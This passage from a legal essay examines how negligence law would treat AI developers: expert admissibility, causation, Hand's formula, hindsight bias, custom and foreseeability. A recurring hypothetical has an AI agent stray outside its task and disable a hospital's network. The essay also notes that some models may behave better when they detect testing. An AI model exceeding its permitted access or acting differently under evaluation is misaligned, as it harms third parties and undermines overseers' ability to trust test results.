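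*Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) shows that a federal court may admit an expert's opinion based on several kinds of evidence taken together. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, developed a rare leukaemia after working with products containing benzene. The disease was too rare for an ordinary statistical study to settle whether benzene could cause it. His expert relied on other evidence, including the accepted link between benzene and the wider family of leukaemias and what scientists knew about how benzene damages chromosomes. The trial judge found each piece of evidence too weak and excluded the testimony. The First Circuit reversed, because scientists draw conclusions from such evidence as a whole and the judge had taken over the jury's job of deciding how convincing it was. Milward still lost, because in 2016 the court upheld the exclusion of another expert, who said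 that benzene had caused Milward's own illness.

California's test resembles *Daubert*, but recent decisions have applied it generously. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2024), an appeals court allowed experts to testify that diesel exhaust had caused a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had concluded that it causes that cancer. The court thought that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their cases merely because research on it is unfinished. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), by contrast, the expert had relied on one study, whose authors warned that their result for a diabetes drug might be a false positive. He admitted that the result could be due to chance and ignored other human studies that had found no link. The appeals court upheld his exclusion.

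Judge Carolyn Kuhl discussed both decisions in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google wanted her to exclude eleven experts on whether their platforms can harm young people. Their lawyers indicated that excluding the experts could end hundreds of plaintiffs' cases, Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* (2025) reports. The companies said that the experts had picked convenient studies, read too much into them and contradicted their own statements outside court. Kuhl replied that such contradictions mostly concern bias, which a lawyer can expose in cross-examination, and that she had to judge the other criticisms expert by expert. She let ten of the eleven testify, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), but barred them from discussing the companies'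 intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. Without her ruling, there might have been no verdict against Meta and YouTube the following March.

In the parallel federal cases in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert evidence. *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by Hollingsworth LLP, whose lawyers usually act for defendants, criticizes her for letting the jury decide questions of reliability that the amended rule assigns to the judge. Its strongest point is that some experts relied on research about social media in general to give opinions about particular design features. An AI developer could make the same objection to an expert who had studied other companies' agents.

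Gonzalez Rogers also excluded experts on the other side, ruling in March 2026 that the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). A judge may likewise exclude an AI developer's optimistic experts, even if their view is respectable, and the jury may then never learn that experts disagree.

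### Proof of causation and proof of notice

Nearly all of these decisions concern causation, whereas foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have recognised before release. A study too weak to prove that a product causes harm can still put a careful company on notice that it might.

If 17.5 million women took a drug that raised the risk of limb defects from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000, about 8,750 more children would have defects. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a study showing this increase could not by itself prove any one child's case. Kozinski wrote that such a result may suggest that a drug causes defects while tending to disprove legal causation. But a careful manufacturer would not ignore the increase. The New Jersey court in *Feldman* likewise thought that a drug company might have to warn before anyone had established cause and effect.

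A study published after the injury comes too late to show notice, but it can still help prove causation, because a chemical's effect on the body does not depend on when scientists discover it.

The rule against hearsay also treats a researcher's warning differently depending on what it is offered to prove. If the patient offers it to prove that AI agents damage outside networks, it is hearsay, and she will usually need an expert to bring its contents before the jury. If she offers it only to prove that the developer had received a warning, it is not hearsay, because she is proving that the developer had read it, not that it was right. She may still need an expert to explain how a competent developer would have reacted, and that expert's testimony must satisfy *Kumho*.

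A plaintiff who proves notice must still prove causation. The Bendectin families would have lost even if they had proved that the manufacturer ignored early warnings. The hospital patient could prove causation more easily, because the records probably show that the agent shut down the computers, so the experts would mostly argue about notice and precautions. But in a chatbot suicide case, the family might prove notice from the company's own records and still lose on causation.

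### How evidence about AI would fare

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under set conditions, fit the *Daubert* factors best. Other researchers with access can repeat them, and their results are rates. When the UK's AI Security Institute reports that a model broke into a simulated network in all 12 of its runs, an expert can calculate how far luck might explain that. An expert can also do this for reassuring results. If an agent completed 3,000 independent trials without leaving its task, the expert could say with 95% confidence that it leaves its task in fewer than about one job in 1,000. If customers ran a million jobs, that rate could still mean almost 1,000 incidents.

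Fit is the harder requirement for evaluations. The institute's result, obtained without safeguards or defenders, is good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of what the agent would do for a paying customer. The developer's clean trials may understate the risk, because some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better in tests. A developer that relies on such tests to show its care will find it hard to argue that tests of the same kind are junk science when a plaintiff cites them. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI, when sued over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, answered that its model GPT-4o had passed state-of-the-art safety testing.

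Incident records describe what agents have already done. They are excellent evidence of notice but poor evidence of how often something happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful jobs went unreported. For the same reason, they have no error rate in the *Daubert* sense. Courts usually require earlier accidents to be substantially similar to the plaintiff's, but many relax this requirement when she offers them only to show that the defendant knew of a possible danger. A federal appeals court did so in *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about a helicopter engine. The hospital patient could therefore probably use an incident in which an agent strayed into a bank's network to show notice, although an expert could not infer from it how likely the hospital outage was.

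Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. The patient might want an expert to testify that the agent had registered the hospital's network as off limits before entering it. James Frye's lie detector is an awkward precedent because it also inferred honesty from physical readings. Researchers can test some interpretability findings by altering part of a model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. But it would be hard to give an error rate for a conclusion about one incident, and outsiders often can't repeat the work because they have no access to the model's internals. A judge would probably exclude the testimony, particularly under *Frye*. The patient may not need it, though. Ramakrishnan points out that courts decide whether people were careless without understanding their neuroscience. If the developer's own researchers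 had written a memo about a worrying pattern before the release, it would be evidence of notice even if the technique was too new to prove anything else.

A witness's personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be the least likely evidence to be admitted. No error rate exists for predictions of human extinction, because nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. If a computer scientist puts the chance at 10% but cannot show how she arrived at that figure, *Joiner* allows a judge to reject her opinion as unsupported. The same applies to a sceptic who cannot support an estimate of practically zero. A forecaster who has predicted hundreds of more ordinary events, by contrast, has a record that others can check. Surveys of experts can help show how widespread a concern was on a given date, but averaging many guesses about extinction does not make them reliable.

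The closest ruling so far came in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a non-profit. Musk's AI expert was Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Russell had discussed the risk of extinction in pre-trial testimony. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers, also the judge in this case, told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, Russell was allowed to tell the jury about cybersecurity threats, misalignment and the danger of a winner-take-all race. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026.

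The ruling was probably about relevance more than reliability. The case was about promises concerning OpenAI's structure, and the judge had warned the lawyers not to let AI's dangers sidetrack them, according to SecurityWeek. In the hospital case, evidence that agents stray outside their tasks would be central. But a judge could still exclude talk of extinction, even if the patient offered it only to show notice, because it might frighten the jury and has little to do with hospital computers.

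### Who would testify for the patient?

Ramakrishnan warns that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses who are both competent and willing to testify. Frontier developers employ much of the best technical talent. Their former employees founded many of the leading independent testing organisations and make up much of the staff, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still hold shares or options in their old employers. The testing organisations also depend on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

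Expert fees are a further obstacle. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). At that rate, 40 hours of work would cost $200,000. A lawyer might risk that much for hundreds of plaintiffs but not for one patient with a modest claim.

The shortage may ease as more cases arise and more people leave the companies. Former employees can also testify as ordinary witnesses to what they saw and heard, without passing the tests for experts. The patient's lawyer can question the developer's experts about the same ties that discourage others from testifying against it. For now, though, the balance of expert opinion in a courtroom could differ a good deal from the balance among researchers, simply because one side found it easier to hire experts.

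### When courts relax the proof of causation

Courts sometimes let a plaintiff reach the jury with weaker evidence of causation than usual. Failure-to-warn cases are a common example. Nobody can really prove what an injured person would have done after reading a better label, so many courts presume she would have heeded it. Ramakrishnan argues that the most important example in practice is asbestos litigation, where courts greatly loosened the ordinary rules, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Borel*.

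In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a hormone drug. She developed a fatal lung disease. The government admitted negligence, but her family still had to show that the excessive dose had caused the disease, rather than the drug at its normal dose. So few people had taken such doses that nobody had studied the question. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

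*Zuchowicz* could help a plaintiff whose case depends on a missing precaution. Suppose the hospital patient proves that the developer carelessly skipped three months of testing. Developers run such tests to catch agents that stray, and this agent strayed. A judge following *Zuchowicz* could therefore let the jury infer that the tests would have caught the problem, even without an expert who could say so for certain. The inference would be much weaker if the patient's own expert conceded that the tests would have found nothing.

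Ramakrishnan describes Calabresi's version of the rule as perhaps especially friendly to plaintiffs, but finds the same tendency throughout negligence law. Judges are more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, partly because juries usually decide breach and causation together. This leniency helps plaintiffs least when experts disagree most about whether the defendant was careless. The government had admitted its mistake in *Zuchowicz*, but the AI developer would argue that respected experts had called its agent safe and that three more months of testing were unnecessary. If the judge thinks it is a close question whether the developer was careless, the patient has weaker grounds for asking for leniency on causation.

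## Must a developer guard against a danger that many experts think unlikely?

The hospital patient still has to prove breach after a judge lets her experts testify. Showing that the danger was foreseeable is not enough, because people reasonably take foreseeable risks all the time. Every driver, for example, knows that he might hit someone. Breach depends on how the risk compared with the burden of reducing it. A developer may therefore be free to ignore a danger that worried some experts, or may have to guard against one that most experts thought unlikely.

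### Weighing the risk against the precaution

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge in New York Harbor. After a tug's crew adjusted mooring lines, the barge drifted, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to call for help. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

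Hand said the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P multiplied by L. Hand did not assign numbers to these. He thought it was fair to expect an attendant to be aboard during the working day in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

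The burden of a precaution includes the benefits other people lose as well as the money the company spends. If three more months of testing delay a useful AI agent, people go without its benefits for those months. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters a great deal for AI, because many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws will help some criminals, but it may help network defenders even more. Releasing it could then be reasonable even though everyone expects some attacks to follow.

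The precaution can also be not selling the product at all. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

### When is a risk small enough to ignore?

In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. Players had hit the ball into that road about six times in roughly 30 years, and nobody is known to have been hurt before. The club could foresee that more balls would land there. But the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the club was not negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it.

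Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought the cost of a higher fence would not have excused the club if the risk had been larger. He said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. His approach is stricter than Hand's formula when the risk is substantial and more lenient when it is tiny.

Lord Reid qualified the lenient part fifteen years later in *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a second case about the Sydney Harbour fire. The dock's owner had lost the first case, *Wagon Mound* (1961), because the evidence was that nobody could have foreseen that the oil would catch fire. The owners of two ships that burned at the dock brought the second case and won. The Privy Council held that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognised a real risk of fire, even if a fire would start only in very exceptional circumstances.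 A reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk without a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, since spilling the oil was illegal and wasteful.

The two cases came out differently mainly because the evidence differed. The dock's own workers had been welding near the oil. If the dock's owner had argued that a fire was foreseeable, the shipowner could have replied that the dock had been careless too, which would have defeated the claim under the law of the time. The owners of the burned ships could argue that the fire was foreseeable without that risk. Two victims of the same AI accident might likewise get opposite rulings on whether it was foreseeable, depending on which experts each could find and what each could argue without undermining their own claim.

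*Wagon Mound (No. 2)* helps the hospital patient more than Lord Reid's other case does. If the developer could have limited its agent to a list of approved networks at almost no cost, most experts' belief that the agent would hardly ever connect to any others would be a poor excuse for not doing so. The developer would have a stronger argument if the only effective precaution was to withhold the agent for a year.

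The developer could cite *Bolton v Stone*, but the cricket club in that case based its belief that the risk was tiny on about 30 years of experience. An expert who thinks a new AI agent is safe usually has a much shorter record. A judge might hesitate to treat a risk as negligible when some experts say it is small but nobody has measured it.

### How much weight do the worried experts need?

An example of Ramakrishnan's shows how much can turn on this. A developer's model might cause $200 billion of harm, and the developer can choose between three safety programmes. The basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. The advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and the comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. (Ramakrishnan uses the figures to discuss companies that could never pay for the harm in full.)

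Moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one costs an extra $150 million and reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion), so on these figures a developer that refused the upgrade would be negligent under Hand's formula.

Now suppose that these are the figures of worried experts, and that sceptics think every risk in the example is a tenth as large.

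| Upgrade | Extra cost | Expected harm avoided, if the worried experts are right | Expected harm avoided, if the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $80 million |

The first two programmes are worth the money even if the sceptics are right. A developer that bought neither could not defend itself by pointing to the experts' disagreement, because its failure to buy them would be unreasonable on either side's figures. The disagreement matters only for the last upgrade, which would cost $150 million and avoid $80 million of expected harm.

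But the developer doesn't know which experts are right. If it gives the worried experts a 10% chance of being right, the last upgrade avoids an expected $152 million of harm (10% of $800 million plus 90% of $80 million), slightly more than it costs. So a developer that is nearly 90% sure the sceptics are right should still buy the programme. If the sceptics thought the upgrade would achieve nothing, the developer would need to give the worried experts about a 19% chance of being right to justify buying it, which would still make them far less likely to be right than the sceptics.

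Under this reasoning, anyone can make a precaution look worthwhile by naming a large enough disaster. If someone claims that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $10 billion, and giving that claim even a 2% weight would justify spending up to $200 million on precautions. Experts' estimates of AI catastrophe often differ by far more than a factor of ten, so the result could depend almost entirely on the most alarming witness's estimate.

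A judge can exclude an estimate with no supporting evidence, and *Bolton v Stone* allows a defendant to disregard a remote enough risk. But neither rule determines how much weight a developer should give a worrying estimate that has some supporting evidence but that most experts reject. It would be sensible to base that weight more on the quality of the evidence than on the number of people who accept the estimate.

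### Jurors do not average the experts

No court asks jurors to do this arithmetic. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard instruction on negligence, which tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The instruction does not mention probabilities or costs, although lawyers may argue about both.

When experts disagree, California judges tell jurors to weigh each opinion against the others. Jurors should examine the reasons and facts behind each opinion, and they may compare the experts' qualifications. They may accept all, part or none of an expert's testimony. They then decide whether the plaintiff has shown that the defendant was more likely than not negligent.

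These instructions are sensible, but they could lead jurors to ask the wrong question. A juror who thinks the sceptics in the example are 80% likely to be right might simply adopt their figures and conclude that the last upgrade was a waste of money and the developer was not negligent. But a careful company that gave the worried experts a 20% chance of being right would have expected the upgrade to prevent $224 million of harm, and would have bought it. The burden of proof applies to whether the developer was careless, so the patient does not have to prove that the danger was more likely than not as large as her experts say.

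Her lawyer could make this point by asking the developer's expert how sure he was, before the release, that his critics were wrong. If he says 85%, he has conceded a significant chance, 15%, that they were right. The instructions allow this argument because a reasonably careful person often takes precautions against things that probably won't happen.

To prove factual cause, however, the plaintiff does need to show a probability above 50%. Just as the Bendectin families needed evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, she must show that the missing precaution would have more than halved the risk of her harm, unless she has other evidence. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive programme removes four-fifths of the risk that remains under the advanced one. That fraction is the same whichever experts are right about the size of the risk, so their disagreement would not stop a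 plaintiff from proving cause. The advanced programme removes only half the risk that remains under the basic one, so a plaintiff who complained that the developer lacked the advanced programme would fall just short without further evidence.

### Judging a risk after the accident

Jurors already know that the accident happened when they consider any of this. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

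Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this might affect a negligence case. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show with recorded testimony about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, when no boats were running, ice or debris could collect under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. Employing one each winter would cost $100,000, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring an operator was worthwhile if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

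Some students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and the others acted as jurors. The jurors learned that the city had decided against it, that a flood had then damaged a bakery, and that the bakery was suing. Both groups heard almost the same witnesses, who disagreed about the danger. For example, one dock inspector said that no boat had broken loose in winter during his ten years there, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years.

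Only 24% of the planners wanted to hire the operator, but 57.7% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. These instructions made almost no difference, as 56% of that group found the city liable.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in real trials. The students decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. And they chose a case in which the evidence put the risk close to the 10% threshold, so a small shift in a student's estimate could reverse the decision. The same is probably true of precautions that divide AI experts.

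Later experiments have mostly found the same bias, and some have found ways to reduce it. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river decides to refurbish their kitchens instead of paying for flood protection. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that it flooded and killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the flood were more inclined to say that the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk, by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate difference.

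When other participants compared a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side, about 80% judged them equally negligent. So most people seem to agree with the law that the outcome should not matter, but to forget this when they see only the case that went wrong. Telling people both possible endings before saying which one happened also helped. This is more concrete than the instruction in Kamin and Rachlinski's study, which left the students to imagine the alternatives themselves.

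Kneer and Skoczeń also had an expert witness state that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. The difference in negligence ratings was then no longer statistically significant, although more than half of the participants still rated the chance of a flood above 5%. This remedy would be hard to use in an AI case because the participants heard only one expert's estimate, whereas jurors in the hospital case would hear conflicting estimates from several experts, and knowing about the outage might influence which estimate they accept.

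Hindsight can also bias judges. In an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, 84 German judges considered a criminal negligence case. Those who knew what harm had occurred found that particular harm more foreseeable than the others did, and were more likely to find negligence. But knowing the outcome made no significant difference to whether they thought harm of some kind was foreseeable. If that holds more widely, hindsight would help the hospital patient most when the court describes her accident narrowly, which is also when foreseeability is otherwise hardest to prove. Earlier research on judges had produced mixed results.

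Some studies have found a smaller effect from hindsight. *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* (Dixon, 2025), a master's-level thesis on the criminal responsibility of parents whose children commit shootings, found that knowing the outcome raised people's estimates of its probability but did not change their judgments of negligence. Attempts to replicate the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment on hindsight bias have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one that succeeded, with 890 participants, and two that failed. The bias is probably real, since many kinds of experiment have found it, but nobody knows how large it is in real juries.

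Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, argues against changing the law in defendants' favour on the strength of such experiments. Jurors in real trials hear more facts, discuss them together and listen to a defence lawyer who can remind them what the defendant knew. Other features of the system, such as jurors' suspicion of people who sue and the difficulty of bringing a claim, help defendants, so removing only the biases that help plaintiffs could make verdicts less accurate overall. Peters would first try fairer measures, such as having the jury decide liability before it hears about the plaintiff's injuries. In one study of mock trials, defendants won more often under this procedure.

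One can also argue that hindsight is often reasonable. Nobody can be certain that he has read a body of evidence correctly, so learning what happened is a reason to think that the evidence pointed that way. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, denies that hindsight bias is a fallacy for roughly this reason. In the safety-programme example, suppose a juror initially thinks that the worried experts and the sceptics are equally likely to be right. With the advanced programme in place, the worried experts put the risk of disaster at 0.5% and the sceptics at 0.05%. If the disaster happens, she should become about 91% confident that the worried experts were right, because the event was ten times as likely on their view.

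That is good reasoning about how dangerous the model was, but it doesn't show what the developer should have believed before the release, when nobody had this extra evidence. Jurors would have to become much more confident in the patient's experts and then set that confidence aside when judging the developer, which would be hard for anyone.

Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad result can still be legitimate evidence of a bad decision, and proposes a way for judges to decide how much weight it deserves and whether a jury should hear it. If a developer had put the chance of an outage at one in a million and the agent disabled a hospital in its first week, a juror could fairly suspect that the developer had miscalculated the risk. The accident would be much weaker evidence of a mistake if the developer had openly estimated the chance at one in 50.

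AI cases add a second kind of hindsight, because the science will have advanced by the time of trial. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sympathises with a future juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its safety tests reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. That juror may find it hard to believe that the experts ever disagreed.

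### Is it enough to do what other developers do?

One response to hindsight bias is to judge defendants by a standard that existed before the accident. Peters reports that Jeffrey Rachlinski has proposed doing this where there is a reliable industry custom. Juries would no longer decide what counts as reasonable care, and the only question would be whether the defendant followed the custom.

Since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, American courts have generally treated following industry custom as good evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings that would have sent them into shelter. Most tugs carried no receiver at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, because a receiver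 was cheap compared with what it protected and an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The same principle would apply if every frontier developer skipped a cheap and effective safety test. The patient's case would be stronger if even one developer ran it, because that would show the test was practical.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. A court deciding what is reasonable, and not just what is common, can consider a document such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, even though no law requires anyone to follow it. That seems right in principle, but this framework may not help a court much. Choi points out that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and that, by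 its own account, the field has not agreed on reliable ways to measure risk, so the patient and the developer could probably both cite it.

### Is it enough to follow a respectable school of opinion?

Doctors get more protection than tug owners. Choi explains that courts judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and that a doctor who follows a minority school of thought can meet the standard even if most other doctors think the treatment is wrong. This rule would greatly help an AI developer when experts are divided.

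The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, but others thought the drugs' small risk of death made them more dangerous than the fractures they prevented. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if another body of doctors disagrees. The jury found for the hospital. English courts have since applied this test to other skilled professions, so an AI developer could try to rely on it.

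Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis, and should expect the experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits. The court said a judge would rarely have grounds to reject expert opinion. The experts in the case had disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a breathing tube into a two-year-old boy, who later suffered brain damage, and the boy's claim failed.

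Some US states have a "two schools of thought" rule. *Jones v. Chidester* (1992) concerned a patient who suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a doctor has a complete defence if he chose a treatment that a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals in his field advocate. A few distinguished supporters would not be enough. Pennsylvania's courts have refused to apply the rule to doctors who failed to recognise what was wrong with the patient.

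This last limit matters for AI because much of the disagreement among experts is about whether a danger exists and how large it is, which is more like a diagnosis than a choice between two treatments. The rule would fit better if the experts agreed that AI agents sometimes act in unintended ways and disagreed only about whether to restrict their access or monitor them.

Even doctors occasionally lose this protection. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Helling had lost much of her sight to glaucoma by age 32. Her eye doctors had not tested for it earlier because it affected only about one in 25,000 people under 40. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine tests at that age. Washington's highest court held the doctors negligent anyway, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, but a judge might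 reason the same way about an AI developer that skipped an easy check for a rare and very serious failure.

Choi thinks a customary standard arguably suits AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because practices are changing quickly and differ from one use to another. It would let developers try different approaches without a jury deciding afterwards that only one of them was reasonable. It would also make AI experts testify about their industry's customs. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. Choi suggests listing the worst practices in AI development, as some organisations already do in cybersecurity.

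In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI systems, and they would develop technical standards together and discipline members who ignore them. In the medical cases, courts defer to doctors partly because doctors have to qualify, owe duties to their patients and can lose their licence. Sharma's proposal would create similar conditions for AI engineers, who have no equivalent now. Engineers at the leading companies also often own shares whose value depends on releasing products.

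A doctor's choice between two treatments also differs from a developer's choice between two levels of testing. Both treatments are meant to help the patient, who bears the risks and can usually refuse. In the hospital case, the developer gains from an early release while a stranger bears much of the risk. Because only a few companies build the most capable models, they could also create a respectable school of opinion largely by agreeing with one another. Choi sees the field's small size as a reason to expect agreement on good standards, but it would also make agreement on low standards easy.

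Even if a court treated the developer as a professional, the patient could argue from *Bolitho* that the experts who called the agent safe had never weighed the risk to people like her. An expert who had considered only how well the agent worked for customers, and not what it might do to other people's networks, would be open to that criticism.

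## Can a developer argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did?

A developer that can't show it followed respectable professional opinion may argue instead that, whatever experts thought about AI agents in general, nobody could have predicted what this one did. That is often true, because even the people who build a model can't predict everything it will do. Whether it is a good defence depends mostly on how the court describes the harm.

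### One accident, two descriptions

In the hospital case, the patient will say only that an AI agent malfunctioned and hurt her, which was easy to foresee. The developer will describe the exact chain of events, from the supplier's unrelated job to the postponed operation. Nobody predicted that chain, not even the experts who had warned about such agents.

| Stage | If the court asks whether an agent might injure someone by malfunctioning | If the court asks whether anyone could have predicted this chain of events |
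|---|---|---|
| Duty (judge) | The developer owed her care, and the case continues | The judge may find no duty and end the case |
| Proximate cause (jury) | Her injury is of the kind that made the release risky | The jury may treat the outage as a freak accident |

The narrow description hurts the plaintiff most when the court is deciding whether the developer owed a duty. Abungu gives a similar example, in which a surgery-scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies. In a state where judges decide duty on the particular facts, the developer could blame an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win summary judgment. If the judge asks the broader question, the developer has to make that argument to the jury instead.

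Courts have sometimes found proximate cause even when the harm followed from a very strange sequence of events. Abungu cites a New York case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable as a matter of law.

English courts also tend to describe the harm broadly in personal injury cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

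*Jolley v Sutton* (2000) is closer to the hospital case. A council had left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable danger was only that a child might fall through the planks. The House of Lords disagreed and held that the council should have expected children to meddle with the boat and hurt themselves in some way. Lord Hoffmann warned against underestimating children's ingenuity in finding unexpected ways to do mischief.

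His point applies well to AI agents. Developers sell them partly on their ability to find solutions nobody specified in advance, so a developer can hardly claim to be surprised when an agent finds a harmful one.

A description can also be too broad. If the court asks only whether AI might hurt somebody, the answer is always yes, and foreseeability no longer limits liability. A court could sensibly choose the level of detail by looking at the precautions the developer could have taken. Restricting an agent to approved networks protects everyone whose computers it might otherwise damage, so the developer didn't need to know which network the agent would enter, or why. That makes "damage to outside networks" about the right level. This isn't an established rule, but it would help the hospital patient, because the experts had warned about damage of that kind.

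### Does opacity make harm unforeseeable?

Some legal scholars think that modern AI puts the idea of foreseeability in doubt. Today's models are neural networks, which developers build by adjusting billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than by writing out rules. Developers usually can't say afterwards why a network gave a particular answer, which engineers call the black box problem.

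Yavar Bathaee made the best-known version of the argument in 2018. As Abungu summarises it, a model can find patterns that no person could see, reach unintuitive solutions and act faster than people can. If its own builders can't foresee what it will do, it is hard to see how the law's reasonable person could. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast how a system will fail, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough. Mark Chinen argues that when a system keeps changing by itself, it becomes almost impossible to say whose fault caused an injury.

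Under negligence law, it is usually enough that the developer could predict its model would sometimes go wrong, even if it couldn't predict when. An engineer may be unable to say what an agent will do on its next job and still know that about one job in 10,000 goes wrong. Similarly, insurers know that some houses will burn down without knowing which.

Bathaee's argument is stronger when a model develops an ability that nobody expected. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as developers built larger models. If a model could suddenly do a kind of damage that no earlier system had come close to, its developer could truthfully say that nobody could have predicted the kind of harm, let alone the details. Developers lose this defence once somebody has demonstrated the ability, as the AI Security Institute's tests did for breaking into company networks.

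Opacity can also make breach hard to prove. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent entered the hospital's network, the patient may struggle to name a precaution that would have stopped it. But this gap in her evidence doesn't mean the danger was unforeseeable.

### Abungu's reply: developers chose the opacity

Abungu argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability. He builds on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar on abstraction, the engineer's practice of deciding what a design will leave out. In their example, an engineer defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, and leaves out where the beans come from. That omission is a choice, even if the engineer never thinks about it.

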